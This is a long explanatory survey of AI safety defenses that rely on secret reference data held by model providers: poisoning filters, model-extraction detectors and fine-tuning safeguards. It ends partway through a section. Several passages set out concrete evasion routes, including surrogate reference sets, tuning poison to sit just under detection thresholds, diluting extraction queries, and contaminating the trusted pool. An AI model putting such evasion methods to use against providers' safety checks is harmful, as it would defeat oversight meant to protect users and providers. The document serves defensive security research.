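# When Safety Defenses Depend on Secret Data Held by the Model Provider

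## What does it mean for a defense to depend on secret data?

Companies that run large AI models, called providers here, let outsiders send text to their models. Some also offer fine-tuning, which trains the provider's model further on data that a customer uploads. Both routes can carry harmful material, such as a request for dangerous instructions or training examples that someone planted to make the model misbehave later (data poisoning). One family of defenses compares each submission with a reference set, a collection of examples that the provider knows to be good or bad and that only the provider can see.

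When a defense compares submissions with secret data, the protection may come from the comparison itself or from attackers not knowing what the data contains. Outsiders can't tell which while the data stays private.

Take an invented detector that guards a fine-tuning service. The provider keeps 10,000 ordinary, harmless training examples as its reference set R. When a customer uploads an example x, an embedding model (a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists) produces the list φ(x). The detector's score is the distance from that list to the nearest reference example:

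$$s(x) = \min_{r \in R} \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(r) \rVert$$

An upload that resembles something in R scores low, and one that resembles nothing in R scores high. Past some threshold q, the detector raises an alarm and the upload never reaches training. (A provider could instead fill R with known harmful examples and raise the alarm when an upload comes too close. The reasoning below carries over with the directions reversed.)

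### How a calibration set fixes the threshold

To choose q, the provider needs to know what harmless uploads usually score. It cannot learn this by scoring the reference set R, because each member of R is at distance zero from itself. So it scores a calibration set of n other harmless examples, none of which are in R. It also chooses the false positive rate a that it can tolerate, which is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags.

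The rule for turning these into a threshold comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that convert almost any score into a decision with a known error rate. As Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set it out, the provider sorts the n calibration scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

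$$\lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 harmless scores and a tolerated rate of 5%, that is 100 × 0.95, so the 95th smallest score becomes the threshold. Say it is 0.40.

A counting argument justifies the rule. If a new harmless upload comes from the same source as the 99 calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score only if it lands in the top five positions, which happens 5% of the time. With only 18 calibration examples, the rule would require the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) gives the minimum number of examples for a rate a as 1/a − 1, which is 19 for a 5% rate.

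That 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the provider might have drawn, but the provider has only one. With 99 examples, the long-run false positive rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, according to the formula in Angelopoulos and Bates, so a provider who aimed for 5% could easily have a rate of 7%. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 points. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that has bought one expensive clean dataset and may have been unlucky with it. The paper constructs stricter rules whose false positive guarantee holds for a chosen share of such companies, though these rules detect somewhat fewer outliers.

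All of this concerns harmless inputs that resemble the calibration set. Even harmless inputs can be flagged more often than intended if they come from elsewhere. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of calibration to email classifiers with a 1% target. In one test, a classifier calibrated on harmless emails from one public collection flagged 2.1% of harmless emails from another. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) studies a related problem, how to notice when the sources behind the calibration data no longer cover incoming jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

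There is no guarantee for inputs that an attacker chose. If a random number replaced the distance in the invented detector, the rule would still flag 5% of harmless uploads, as intended, but only about 5% of harmful ones. Less extreme cases occur in practice. At the same 1% target, Bista and colleagues found that three classifiers all kept their false positives under 1% on data like the calibration set, but caught 99.5%, 87.5% and 56.4% of the spam and phishing. They exclude both detection and robustness to attackers from their guarantee.

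*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 benign ones and ran three anomaly detectors over the mixture, with the cutoff set to flag 2% of examples. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples, while flagging 2% at random would have caught about two.

### What an attacker gains from each secret

"The defense is secret" can mean that the method, the distribution the data came from, the particular examples, or the threshold is secret. Keeping each of these secret gives a different amount of protection. Suppose an attacker has a harmful training example that scores 0.70 and wants to lower its score below 0.40 while preserving the example's effect.

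The method here is the embedding model plus the distance rule. An attacker who has the embedding model can compute φ for any draft in private and see how each change moves it. Without the model, the attacker has to guess or use a substitute. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) reports that security companies often rely on hiding the features their systems measure, but that an attacker may be able to alter hidden features indirectly or find substitutes for them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls it unreasonable to assume that the algorithm will stay hidden. This applies Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography to machine learning.

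Knowing the distribution means knowing what kind of data the provider used and where it came from. This helps an attacker a lot, because they can collect similar data and build a surrogate, a private stand-in for the hidden detector with its own reference set, calibration set and threshold. If the attacker also has the embedding model, the surrogate's threshold will probably be close to 0.40. The distribution is also hard to hide. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) observes that anyone who knows what a classifier is for knows roughly what its training data looked like. For example, a network that tells animals apart has learned from pictures of animals. The invented detector's distribution is even harder to hide, because the false positive guarantee only holds if the calibration set resembles what ordinary customers upload, and those customers know what they upload.

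An attacker who has the particular examples in R and knows the method no longer has to estimate. They can compute the real score of any draft without sending anything to the provider, and can search R for odd entries that happen to lie near harmful material. An attacker who has only a surrogate can't be as certain. Suciu and colleagues note that an attacker's substitute data may have gaps that the real data lacks, which leads the attacker to overestimate how well an attack will work. With the detector, the attacker's collection might contain some unusual text that R does not, and an upload designed to lie near that text would be flagged.

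The threshold is a single number, of little use to an attacker who has no way to compute scores. An attacker who can compute them can use the threshold to decide how ordinary a harmful example needs to look. Making the example look more ordinary usually weakens it, so an attacker who knows the threshold is 0.40 can stop at a score of 0.39, while one who doesn't might go down to 0.20 to be safe and lose much of the effect. Anyone who can score the examples in a leaked calibration set can also work out the threshold, but nobody can recover the set's 99 examples from the threshold alone.

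### How to describe an attack on the detector

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defense because, without one, no experiment could contradict the claim that the defense works. For the invented detector, the threat model might be that the attacker wants harmful examples to reach training, knows the embedding model but not R, and can upload 500 examples and see which ones raise an alarm.

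The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines standard labels for how much an attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, which here means the embedding model, all 10,000 reference examples, the calibration set and the threshold. A black-box attacker can submit uploads and see the answers, but knows little or nothing else. Gray-box covers everything in between, including an attacker who has none of the provider's data but has other data from the same distribution.

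Authors do not always use the labels this way, which can mislead readers about defenses that rely on private data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi et al., 2026) presents a defense that removes poisoned images from a training set by comparing them with a few images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. The paper uses "white-box" for an attacker who has the network that computes the features but does not know which verified images the defender will use. That attacker is gray-box by NIST's definition. A reader would be wrong to assume from the "white-box" label that the defense would still work if those images leaked.

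An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defense it faces. It can be adaptive even if the attacker doesn't know everything about that defense. An attacker facing the invented detector, for example, could use a surrogate in place of R. A non-adaptive attacker would upload the same poisoned examples that worked against an undefended model, and Carlini and colleagues think that stopping such an attacker is very weak evidence that a defense works. *VectorSmuggle* (2026), a study of hiding stolen data inside stored embeddings, shows why. Simple anomaly detectors worked against attackers who ignored them, but an attacker who knew the detector and optimized against it found changes that made the altered data score as more normal than the clean data.

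Two rates measure how well a defense works. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. If 20 of 200 harmful uploads get past the detector and change the model as the attacker intended, the rate is 10%. This rate means little without the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless uploads that the detector flags, because a detector that flags every upload has an attack success rate of zero.

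Han and colleagues give a good illustration. Against one poisoning attack that succeeded in 95% of trials with no defense, both SAGE and an older method, EPIC, brought the rate down to 5%. SAGE discarded about 900 of the 50,000 training images on average and EPIC about 20,000. From their counts, SAGE threw out roughly 0.8% of the harmless images and EPIC 41%. (They themselves report false positives as a share of the images removed, which puts SAGE at about 46% for the same result, so it is worth checking the denominator before comparing papers.)

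### When the protection depends on secrecy

A defense depends on secret data if publishing the data would weaken its protection. Keeping a reference set private doesn't establish this, since the provider may do so because the set contains customers' messages or was expensive to collect. Testing for dependence means giving the attacker the data, letting the attacker adapt to it, and measuring the attack success rate again. Repeating the old attack isn't enough because it doesn't use what the attacker has learned. If the success rate against the invented detector rises from 10% to 60%, the gain from secrecy is 50 percentage points. If it stays at 10%, the detector uses private data but doesn't depend on its secrecy.

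Some properties of a detector can depend on secret data while others don't. The false positive guarantee would still hold if the data were published, because the counting argument behind it involves only harmless uploads and doesn't assume the data is secret. Planting examples in the calibration set is a separate problem, which Bista and colleagues list as a direct threat. No similar argument shows that the detector would still stop attackers after the data was published.

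*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) tests a defense against membership inference, the attempt to work out whether a given example is in a hidden dataset. The defense protects a record with eight companion images, called shields, which the evaluation treats as public. Even an attacker who knew and queried all eight did essentially no better than the 1% that false alarms alone would produce. The defense therefore doesn't depend on keeping the shields secret, at least against the attacks in the evaluation.

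It is less certain how much SAGE depends on secret data. Its default reference set on the main benchmark has only 22 images, 20 clean and two poisoned, and Han and colleagues assume in their threat model that the attacker doesn't know them. They don't claim that SAGE works against an attacker who knows the images while constructing the poison. They leave adaptive attacks to future work, so nobody has yet measured how much of SAGE's protection would remain if the 22 images leaked.

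## When is it reasonable to rely on a secret?

Until someone tests a defense like SAGE against a leak, the question is whether a provider can sensibly rely on its secret. Long before machine learning, cryptographers concluded that a system may depend on a secret password or key but shouldn't depend on a secret design. A reference set is hard to classify because it has something in common with both.

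### Why security engineers distrust secret designs

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. One, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy could capture it without causing trouble. Another is that its users must be able to change the key whenever they like. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people often forget this requirement, though it matters just as much for secret datasets.

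Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the material parts of a system, such as its tables, dictionaries and machines, and not to the key. He condemned the French army's code dictionary, a book that replaced words and phrases with groups of numbers, because too many people had to hold it and any battle could expose it. The reference set is more like that dictionary than like a key, because both are large collections of entries that have to stay private.

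Secret designs tend to leak. Kerckhoffs recounts that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lérida. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, similarly argues that an insider can leak a model and that anyone with a device that runs it can reverse-engineer it.

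A leaked design is also slow to replace. Commanders in the field can't change their conventions quickly, so an enemy with a stolen dictionary can keep reading their messages until every commander has a new one.

Hidden designs also go untested. Kerckhoffs describes a coded dispatch that reached the French war ministry while the official who handled such messages was away. The minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try reading it without the key, and the son read it within hours. Kerckhoffs blamed such misplaced confidence partly on the lack of serious published work on codebreaking.

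Saltzer and Schroeder turned these concerns into a principle they called open design. Protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a whole mechanism. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without compromising it, and a skeptical user can check whether it is good enough.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used" and also knows how likely each key is. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic". One objection was that codebreakers often don't know which kind of cipher they face. Shannon replied that the choice of cipher can be treated as part of the key.

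His reply gives a way to measure how much protection a secret design adds. If an enemy considers three kinds of cipher equally likely, hiding the choice adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the key (each bit doubles the number of possibilities). A provider that hides which of eight public embedding models its detector uses gains three bits, but an attacker can prepare for all eight.

### Two conditions for a legitimate secret

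Carlini and colleagues accept that a machine learning defense may keep a small amount of information secret, as long as its designers justify doing so. They give two conditions that such a secret should generally meet:

- It must be easy to replace, meaning that there is an efficient way to generate a new one if the old one leaks.
- It must be impossible to extract, meaning that an attacker who can query the system learns nothing about it.

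*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) similarly concludes from the 1883 requirements that a system should have few secrets and that they should be easy to replace, because each one is a potential point of failure. In machine learning, resistance to extraction should be a separate condition for relying on a secret, because attackers can query the deployed model.

Carlini and colleagues give an example of a bad secret, a fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output of a classifier. Suppose the classifier gives an image the scores (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for three categories, and the service returns (0.75, 0.12, 0.13). An attacker who knows the original scores can subtract them from the returned ones and get the secret, (0.05, −0.08, 0.03), from a single query. The provider can generate a new vector instantly, but the attacker can recover that one with the next query.

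Their example of an acceptable secret is a new set of random values that the defender draws for each input. The same subtraction then reveals only a vector the service will never use again. Such a secret fits Kerckhoffs's principle if the defense still works when the attacker knows the distribution of the random values.

A secret can meet both conditions and still fail to stop attacks. If the fresh vectors average to zero, an attacker can send the same image 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the noise to about a tenth without predicting any of the vectors. The two conditions only concern whether a secret will stay secret, so the defense needs separate evidence that it stops attacks.

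A paper can also claim that a defense meets the conditions when it only partly does. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) proposes transforming each image with a secret key before the classifier sees it, and claims that the key is both replaceable and impossible to extract. But replacing the key requires retraining the model, so changing even a short key can take a lot of compute. The paper also assumes that the attacker never sees an output produced with the correct key. This excludes the queries that the extraction condition covers, and a provider that serves the public couldn't assume it.

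### How a reference set fares

A computer can generate a new random key in a fraction of a second, but replacing the invented detector's reference set takes much longer. The provider has to collect 10,000 new examples, check that each is harmless, score a calibration set against them and choose a new threshold. At one minute per example, the checking alone would take one person 167 hours, or about four working weeks. A company could do this occasionally, but it isn't what Carlini and colleagues mean by easily replaceable.

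The larger problem is that the false positive guarantee holds only if the new set resembles the old one. If the leaked examples came from the same source as the new calibration set, the counting argument applies to them too, and each has a 95% chance of scoring below the new threshold. So an attacker who built harmful drafts close to the old examples still has a good starting point. The provider could use a different kind of data, but would then flag more harmless uploads. Changing a key avoids this problem because the old key becomes useless to an attacker.

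The provider also has to find out about the leak. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss systems that can't prevent a theft but reliably reveal it, such as a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, where a thief has to damage the cabinet to get in. They thought this rarely worked for computers, because a break-in usually causes no physical damage and a clever attacker can erase the traces. Someone who copies a reference set leaves the original in place. So does someone who copies a key, but a provider can change keys on a schedule without waiting for evidence of theft. It can't replace a reference set often, because each replacement takes four weeks of checking.

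Kerckhoffs considered the ability to change keys essential, but even for keys, he called replacement a deceptive advantage that an army shouldn't count on during a long campaign.

A leak would also affect every customer's uploads at once, because all the detector's verdicts depend on the same reference set. A stolen password, by contrast, usually exposes one account. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimize mechanisms that all users share and depend on, partly because such mechanisms can carry information between users.

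The extraction condition is harder still to meet. For any two uploads x and y, the detector's scores satisfy

$$s(y) \le s(x) + \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(y) \rVert$$

because the reference example nearest to x can't be farther from y than the two distances combined. Suppose the service reveals that x scored 0.10. An attacker who has the embedding model and knows the threshold can then be sure that every upload within 0.30 of x will pass. One answer has cleared a whole region. If the service returns only "pass" or "alarm", a pass reveals less, but it still shows that some reference example lies within 0.40 of x. A wrong guess at a random key, by comparison, rules out only that one key.

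Interpreted strictly, the condition excludes any detector whose verdicts customers can see. In practice, the number of queries an attacker needs to learn something useful matters, and only experiments can determine that number.

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) avoids part of this problem by requiring the secret part of a defense to depend on a key and not on the data, so that nobody can learn it from the training set. A reference set can't meet that requirement because it consists of data.

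### Is a dataset just a large key?

A provider could reply that Kerckhoffs allowed secret keys and that a reference set is just a long key. Its length is not a problem in itself. Shannon showed that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so the most secure ciphers need very long keys.

A small change to the detector makes the reply more convincing. Suppose the provider publishes a pool of 10,000 harmless examples, the embedding model and the method, and hides only which 100 examples it drew at random as its reference set. The selection is now the key, and the provider can replace it by drawing another 100 examples and recomputing the threshold, because someone has already checked the whole pool. This version meets the replacement condition, at least in terms of effort.

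The number of possible selections is also enormous. Measured in bits, it is

$$\log_2 \binom{10000}{100} \approx 803$$

For comparison, take a key of 150 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), each drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000. One of the defenses discussed later uses a key of this length. It has

$$150 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 2245$$

bits. Standard encryption keys have 128 or 256 bits, so nobody is going to guess either the key or the selection.

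Saltzer and Schroeder call the effort needed to get around a protection its work factor. A computer trying a million passwords per second would exhaust all 456,976 four-letter passwords in under half a second. But they warn that this calculation is little help in judging many mechanisms, because attackers defeat them indirectly.

The hidden selection has exactly this weakness. Suppose an attacker's harmful draft lies within 0.40 of 300 of the 10,000 examples in the pool. The draft passes if at least one of those 300 is among the hidden 100, and the probability of that is about

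$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{100} \approx 0.95$$

The attacker gets through 95% of the time without learning any of the 803 bits. They can count the draft's neighbors in the public pool before uploading anything. If the pool were private, they could make a rougher estimate from similar data.

The attacker could also draw 100 examples of their own from the pool and use them as a surrogate. On average, only one would also be in the provider's set, and more than a third of the time none would, but the surrogate's scores could still be close to the real ones. By contrast, a check that requires the exact key would reject a guess with 149 of the 150 tokens right.

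Shannon's assumption that the enemy knows the probability of each key helps explain how a secret key differs from a secret reference set. When all keys are equally likely, knowing the probabilities doesn't help the enemy guess the key. But an attacker who knows how likely each possible reference set is knows what kind of data the provider used, and that may be most of what the attacker needs.

Old ciphers can also have many keys and give little protection. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, or 88 bits. Yet Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of intercepted ciphertext are enough to determine an English message. Codebreakers use the regularities of language to work out a few letters and build on those, rather than trying the keys one at a time. Kerckhoffs thought that finding the sign for E was generally enough to get the rest.

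The 95% figure assumes that a harmful draft can be close to 300 harmless examples and still cause harm. Making the draft look that ordinary might prevent the harm. In that case the detector works, but it would also work if the provider published the selection.

Some datasets are keys. Saltzer and Schroeder describe users who carry a list of passwords and cross each one off after using it. If the passwords are random, the list meets both conditions about as well as any key does. Having similar passwords doesn't help an attacker, a new list is easy to make, and a rejected guess reveals only that it was wrong. The detector, by contrast, measures distance so that it can recognize ordinary uploads it has never seen, which also lets similar data substitute for its reference set.

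### The case for hiding the data anyway

A provider still need not publish its reference set. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) say that the intuition behind hiding a system is technically correct. If a system is already well built, keeping its details private may make it harder to attack, because attackers first have to work out how it operates. But obscurity should be one protection among several, not the main one.

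Hall and colleagues also describe a reason for secrecy that they think has no good analogue in security. Once people know which metric decides an outcome, they game it, and the metric becomes less useful. This applies to a detector's score and threshold. Hall and colleagues still see important benefits in disclosing metrics, because anyone who analyzes a system without knowing its metrics will probably understand it poorly. They add that AI blurs the usual line between a system's design and its private data. This makes it hard to follow the advice "publish the design and hide the data" when a detector's reference set is both.

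Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, challenges Kerckhoffs's principle more directly. Modern cryptography assumes that attackers have limited computing power but will find any workable attack. Pavlovic asks why their skill at logic and programming should be treated as unlimited when their computing power isn't. He also objects that the standard models let attackers probe a system freely while defenders learn nothing about them, and suggests that defenders could gain some security by studying the attackers and adapting.

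For the invented detector, this is a real argument for secrecy. An attacker without the reference set must use a surrogate or send uploads that the provider can log. A customer whose uploads keep landing just above the threshold might stand out. But this helps the provider only if it monitors the logs, and a good surrogate means the attacker needs fewer uploads. Pavlovic concedes that hackers' continuing successes seem to justify the pessimistic view of attackers.

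Papernot is more skeptical and thinks a secret design adds little security in machine learning. The design can leak, and attackers can also query a hidden model to build a substitute. Attacks that work on the substitute often work on the original because different models tend to make similar mistakes. His argument is about hidden models, so it doesn't settle how well a surrogate reference set would work.

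Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. If a design violates one, they advised reviewing it carefully to make sure any resulting trouble is accounted for or unimportant. For a private reference set, that means testing the detector against attackers who have the data. Outsiders can't run this test without access to the data, and anyone given a copy could leak it.

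Companies already deal with a similar problem by hiring outside auditors, and Hall and colleagues note that these companies often commit in advance to publishing the auditors' report. A provider could give auditors the 10,000 examples and the threshold under a confidentiality agreement, then publish the auditors' measurement of the gain from secrecy while keeping the examples private.

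## How do providers use private reference data to block attacks?

The hypothetical detector judges one upload at a time by its nearest neighbor. Researchers have built other defenses that use private data to clean a training set before training starts, monitor the stream of customer queries, or keep a model refusing harmful requests while it trains on a customer's uploads. What an attacker would gain by seeing the data varies a lot between these defenses.

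### Cleaning poisoned training data

SAGE removes poisoned images by comparing them with a few verified ones. It deals with attacks that make barely visible changes to some training images and leave their labels correct. A model trained on these images misclassifies one image chosen by the attacker but otherwise behaves normally. The defender starts with the suspect training set, an expert's verdicts on a few of its images, and a feature extractor, here a network that turns an image into a list of 256 numbers.

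Han and colleagues train the extractor on CIFAR-100, a public collection of small photos in 100 categories that doesn't overlap with the datasets under attack. Each training step draws 800 photos, eight per category. A quarter of them serve as a reference set with known labels, and the network predicts the categories of the rest from their similarity to those references. To predict accurately, it must place photos of the same category close together. Training took about half an hour on one graphics card, and the defender can reuse the extractor on other datasets.

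To check a training image x, SAGE computes its cosine similarity to each verified image j. This measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1. The verified images then vote, and the more similar ones count for more:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(x,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(x,j)}}$$

Here g_j is 1 if the expert found image j poisoned and 0 if it was clean. The network also learns τ, which controls how strongly the vote favors the most similar images. SAGE removes x if the result is 0.5 or more.

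With 20 clean images and only two poisoned ones, the poisoned images win the vote only if x resembles them clearly more than it resembles the clean ones. Suppose τ is 10 and x has a similarity of 0.5 to every clean image. If its similarity to both poisoned images is 0.9, they get about 85% of the vote and SAGE removes x. If that similarity is 0.7, they get about 42% and SAGE keeps x.

Han and colleagues tested three attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories. The attacker poisoned 500 of the images. They ran each attack at three strengths, with 20 trials per strength. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials, depending on the setting. With SAGE, no setting had more than one success in 20 trials, or 5%. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images, and it discarded at most just under 2% of the training set.

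SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 categories. It found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though this was enough to cut attack success from 30% to 10%. SAGE also weakened four backdoor attacks, which make a model misclassify any image that carries a certain pattern, reducing their success from about 90% to between 13% and 46%.

The verified images mainly need to cover every category. In one comparison, SAGE removed roughly 200 clean images when the verified images were spread evenly over the ten categories, and 1,500 to 2,200 when they were drawn at random. Keeping the verified images secret may therefore offer little protection, because if any two ordinary images per category will do, an attacker can probably choose their own and get similar votes.

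Han and colleagues don't claim that SAGE stops an attacker who knows the verified images. But they say SAGE would be hard to target because the attacker doesn't have the extractor's weights, and the expert typically chooses the verified images after the poison is in place.

Neither obstacle looks very large. An attacker could train a similar extractor from public photos in half an hour, although it is unclear how closely its similarities would match the real ones. The two verified poisons come from the training set, so they are among the attacker's own 500 images. The attacker doesn't know which two they are, but knows how much all 500 resemble one another. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, so that recognizing two of them wouldn't expose the rest. Hiding the extractor or the verified images wouldn't prevent this, but each poisoned image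 would then do less harm on its own, and nobody has measured that trade-off.

Replacing the 22 images would also take more work than inspecting 22 images, because someone has to find two poisoned ones. If 1% of the training set is poisoned and the expert inspects images at random without making mistakes, finding two takes about 200 inspections on average.

### When the trusted data is itself poisoned

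Most earlier defenses of this type used only clean examples, and they used many more of them. In Han and colleagues' survey, two methods assume the defender has 100 clean images, and three assume 1,000. Another method, De-Pois, assumes 20% of the training set, or 10,000 images on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks toward 0.5%, which would still be 250 images on CIFAR-10.

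Collections of this size are likely to contain some poison. Han and colleagues cite *Meta-Sift*, a 2023 study by Zeng and colleagues, which tested five defenses that rely on a trusted set. All five failed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. One defense used a set of 100 images, and a single poisoned image made it perform worse than a random baseline. Zeng and colleagues also had 48 professional annotators inspect poison from 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images with correct labels, the kind SAGE is meant to catch.

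Suppose 1% of a training set is poisoned and a provider picks 100 images that pass an inspection of this quality. About 0.86% of the images that pass will be poisoned, so the chance that the trusted set contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0086)^{100} \approx 0.58$$

The attacker doesn't need to know which images the provider picked. Keeping the set private doesn't protect against this kind of failure, and it means fewer people can notice the bad image.

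For SAGE's 20 clean images, the same calculation gives 16%. Han and colleagues assume the expert gets these right, which is more realistic for 20 images than for 1,000. They didn't test the effect of a mistake.

### Spotting attempts to copy a model

In a model extraction attack, someone sends many queries to a provider's model and trains a copy on the answers to avoid the cost of developing their own. Each query may be ordinary, such as a sentence from Wikipedia, so examining queries one at a time reveals little.

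*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that examines queries in batches of 1,500. The provider keeps a pool of past queries that it believes were harmless. The detector uses a public embedding model to test whether a new batch looks like a sample from that pool. If it doesn't, the detector raises one alarm for the whole batch, without judging individual queries.

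The measure is called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For m incoming queries x and n queries y from the pool, its square is estimated as

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

where k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical queries and falls toward 0 as they get farther apart. The first term is the average similarity between two incoming queries, the second is the same for two pool queries, and the last is twice the average similarity between an incoming query and a pool query. If both batches come from the same source, all three averages are about equal, say 0.50, and the total is about zero. If the incoming queries resemble each other more (0.70) and the pool less (0.40), the total is 0.70 + 0.50 − 0.80 = 0.40.

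To set the threshold, the provider compares harmless batches with each other 1,000 times and takes the 95th percentile. This should give a false positive rate of about 5%, but Liu and colleagues measured 0.3%, probably because they average each incoming batch's scores against 20 samples from the pool, while the threshold comes from single comparisons, which vary more. When they used one sample per batch, the rate was 5.3%.

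Across 14 pairings of attack queries with harmless traffic, the detector caught every batch made up entirely of attack queries. An attacker can try to evade detection by mixing in harmless queries or spreading the attack over many accounts. The detection rate was still 100% when attack queries made up a quarter of the batch, but it fell to 93.7% at a tenth and 59% at a twentieth.

Detection drops quickly because the formula squares the attacker's share of the batch, ρ. Leaving aside sampling noise, the squared discrepancy is ρ² times what it would be for a batch made up entirely of attack queries. It falls to a hundredth of that value when ρ is 10%, and to a four-hundredth when ρ is 5%. Copying the model this way takes longer, because keeping attack queries to 5% of the traffic requires 19 harmless queries for every useful one.

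Liu and colleagues also tested queries chosen to look harmless. They used an existing attack, MeaeQ, to copy a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. One adaptive version penalized queries that raised the MMD, and the other picked queries closer to the region that the detector accepts.

| Queries | Detection at 5% attack traffic | Detection at 10% or more | Accuracy of the copy | Agreement with the original model |
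|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MeaeQ | 84% | 100% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| Penalty on MMD | 70% | 100% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Closer to accepted region | 78% | 100% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

The attacker gave up a lot of the copy's accuracy for a small improvement in stealth. Guessing would be right about half the time on this task, so the copy lost about a third of its accuracy above chance. The main experiments used 50 batches per setting. If this test did too, the difference between 84% and 78% is only three batches. Liu and colleagues don't present the detector as a complete defense, and they expect an attacker could do better by choosing from more queries or paraphrasing them.

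This test doesn't measure how much secrecy helps, because it doesn't compare attackers who have the provider's pool with attackers who have similar data. Hiding the particular queries probably adds little protection, since the MMD depends on the pool only through averages, and any large sample from the same source would give nearly the same averages. It could help more to hide what kind of queries the pool contains. In the experiments, the harmless traffic came from public collections such as film reviews and chat logs, but a real provider would use its own customers' queries, which outsiders know less about.

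Using customers' queries creates another risk, because someone may have been slowly copying the model while the provider collected the pool. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced part of the pool with attack queries and recalculated the threshold.

| Attack queries in the pool | False positive rate | Detection at 5% attack traffic | Detection at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
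| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The table's erratic-looking results follow from the same formula. The signal depends on (ρ − c)², where ρ is the share of attack queries in the traffic and c is their share in the pool. If the pool is 10% attack queries, harmless traffic differs from it by ten percentage points and almost always raises an alarm. Traffic that is also 10% attack queries matches the pool, so the detector never catches it.

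An attacker could cause this without seeing the pool, so for this detector, keeping the pool clean seems to matter more than keeping it secret. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with data the provider has good reason to trust and controlling what gets added later.

### Protecting fine-tuning services

Training on even a few harmful examples can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. A provider could try to find and remove those examples, as the invented detector does. Three defenses for fine-tuning services instead leave the examples in the training data and change how the model trains, using harmful prompts that the provider chose in advance. A fourth defense uses similar data to protect people who download a model and fine-tune it themselves.

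**Safety Anchor.** Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, pick a few harmful questions, which they call anchors. Before training, the provider runs each anchor a through the original model and stores its final hidden state h₀(a), the list of numbers from which the model chooses the first token of its answer. Training then minimizes

$$L_{\text{user}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{a} \lVert h(a) - h_0(a) \rVert^2$$

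The first term is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, and K is the number of anchors. The second term grows as the model's response to the anchors drifts from the original. In the main experiments, λ was 50 and 10% of the customer's data was harmful. Without a defense, a moderation model classified an average of 70.7% of the trained model's answers to harmful questions as harmful across four tasks. With eight anchors, the average was 5.7%.

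On one task, a single anchor worked nearly as well. Lu and colleagues think this is because the original model represents most harmful questions in a similar way. The average squared distance from an anchor about making a bomb was 2.5 for other harmful questions and 6.8 for harmless inputs, so holding the anchor in place also holds nearby questions in place. They drew the anchors at random and found that the choice made little difference.

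**SafeHold.** A model can begin with a refusal and then provide the harmful content anyway. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at 32 harmful requests for which a fine-tuned model had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal. The model went on to comply with 22 of them.

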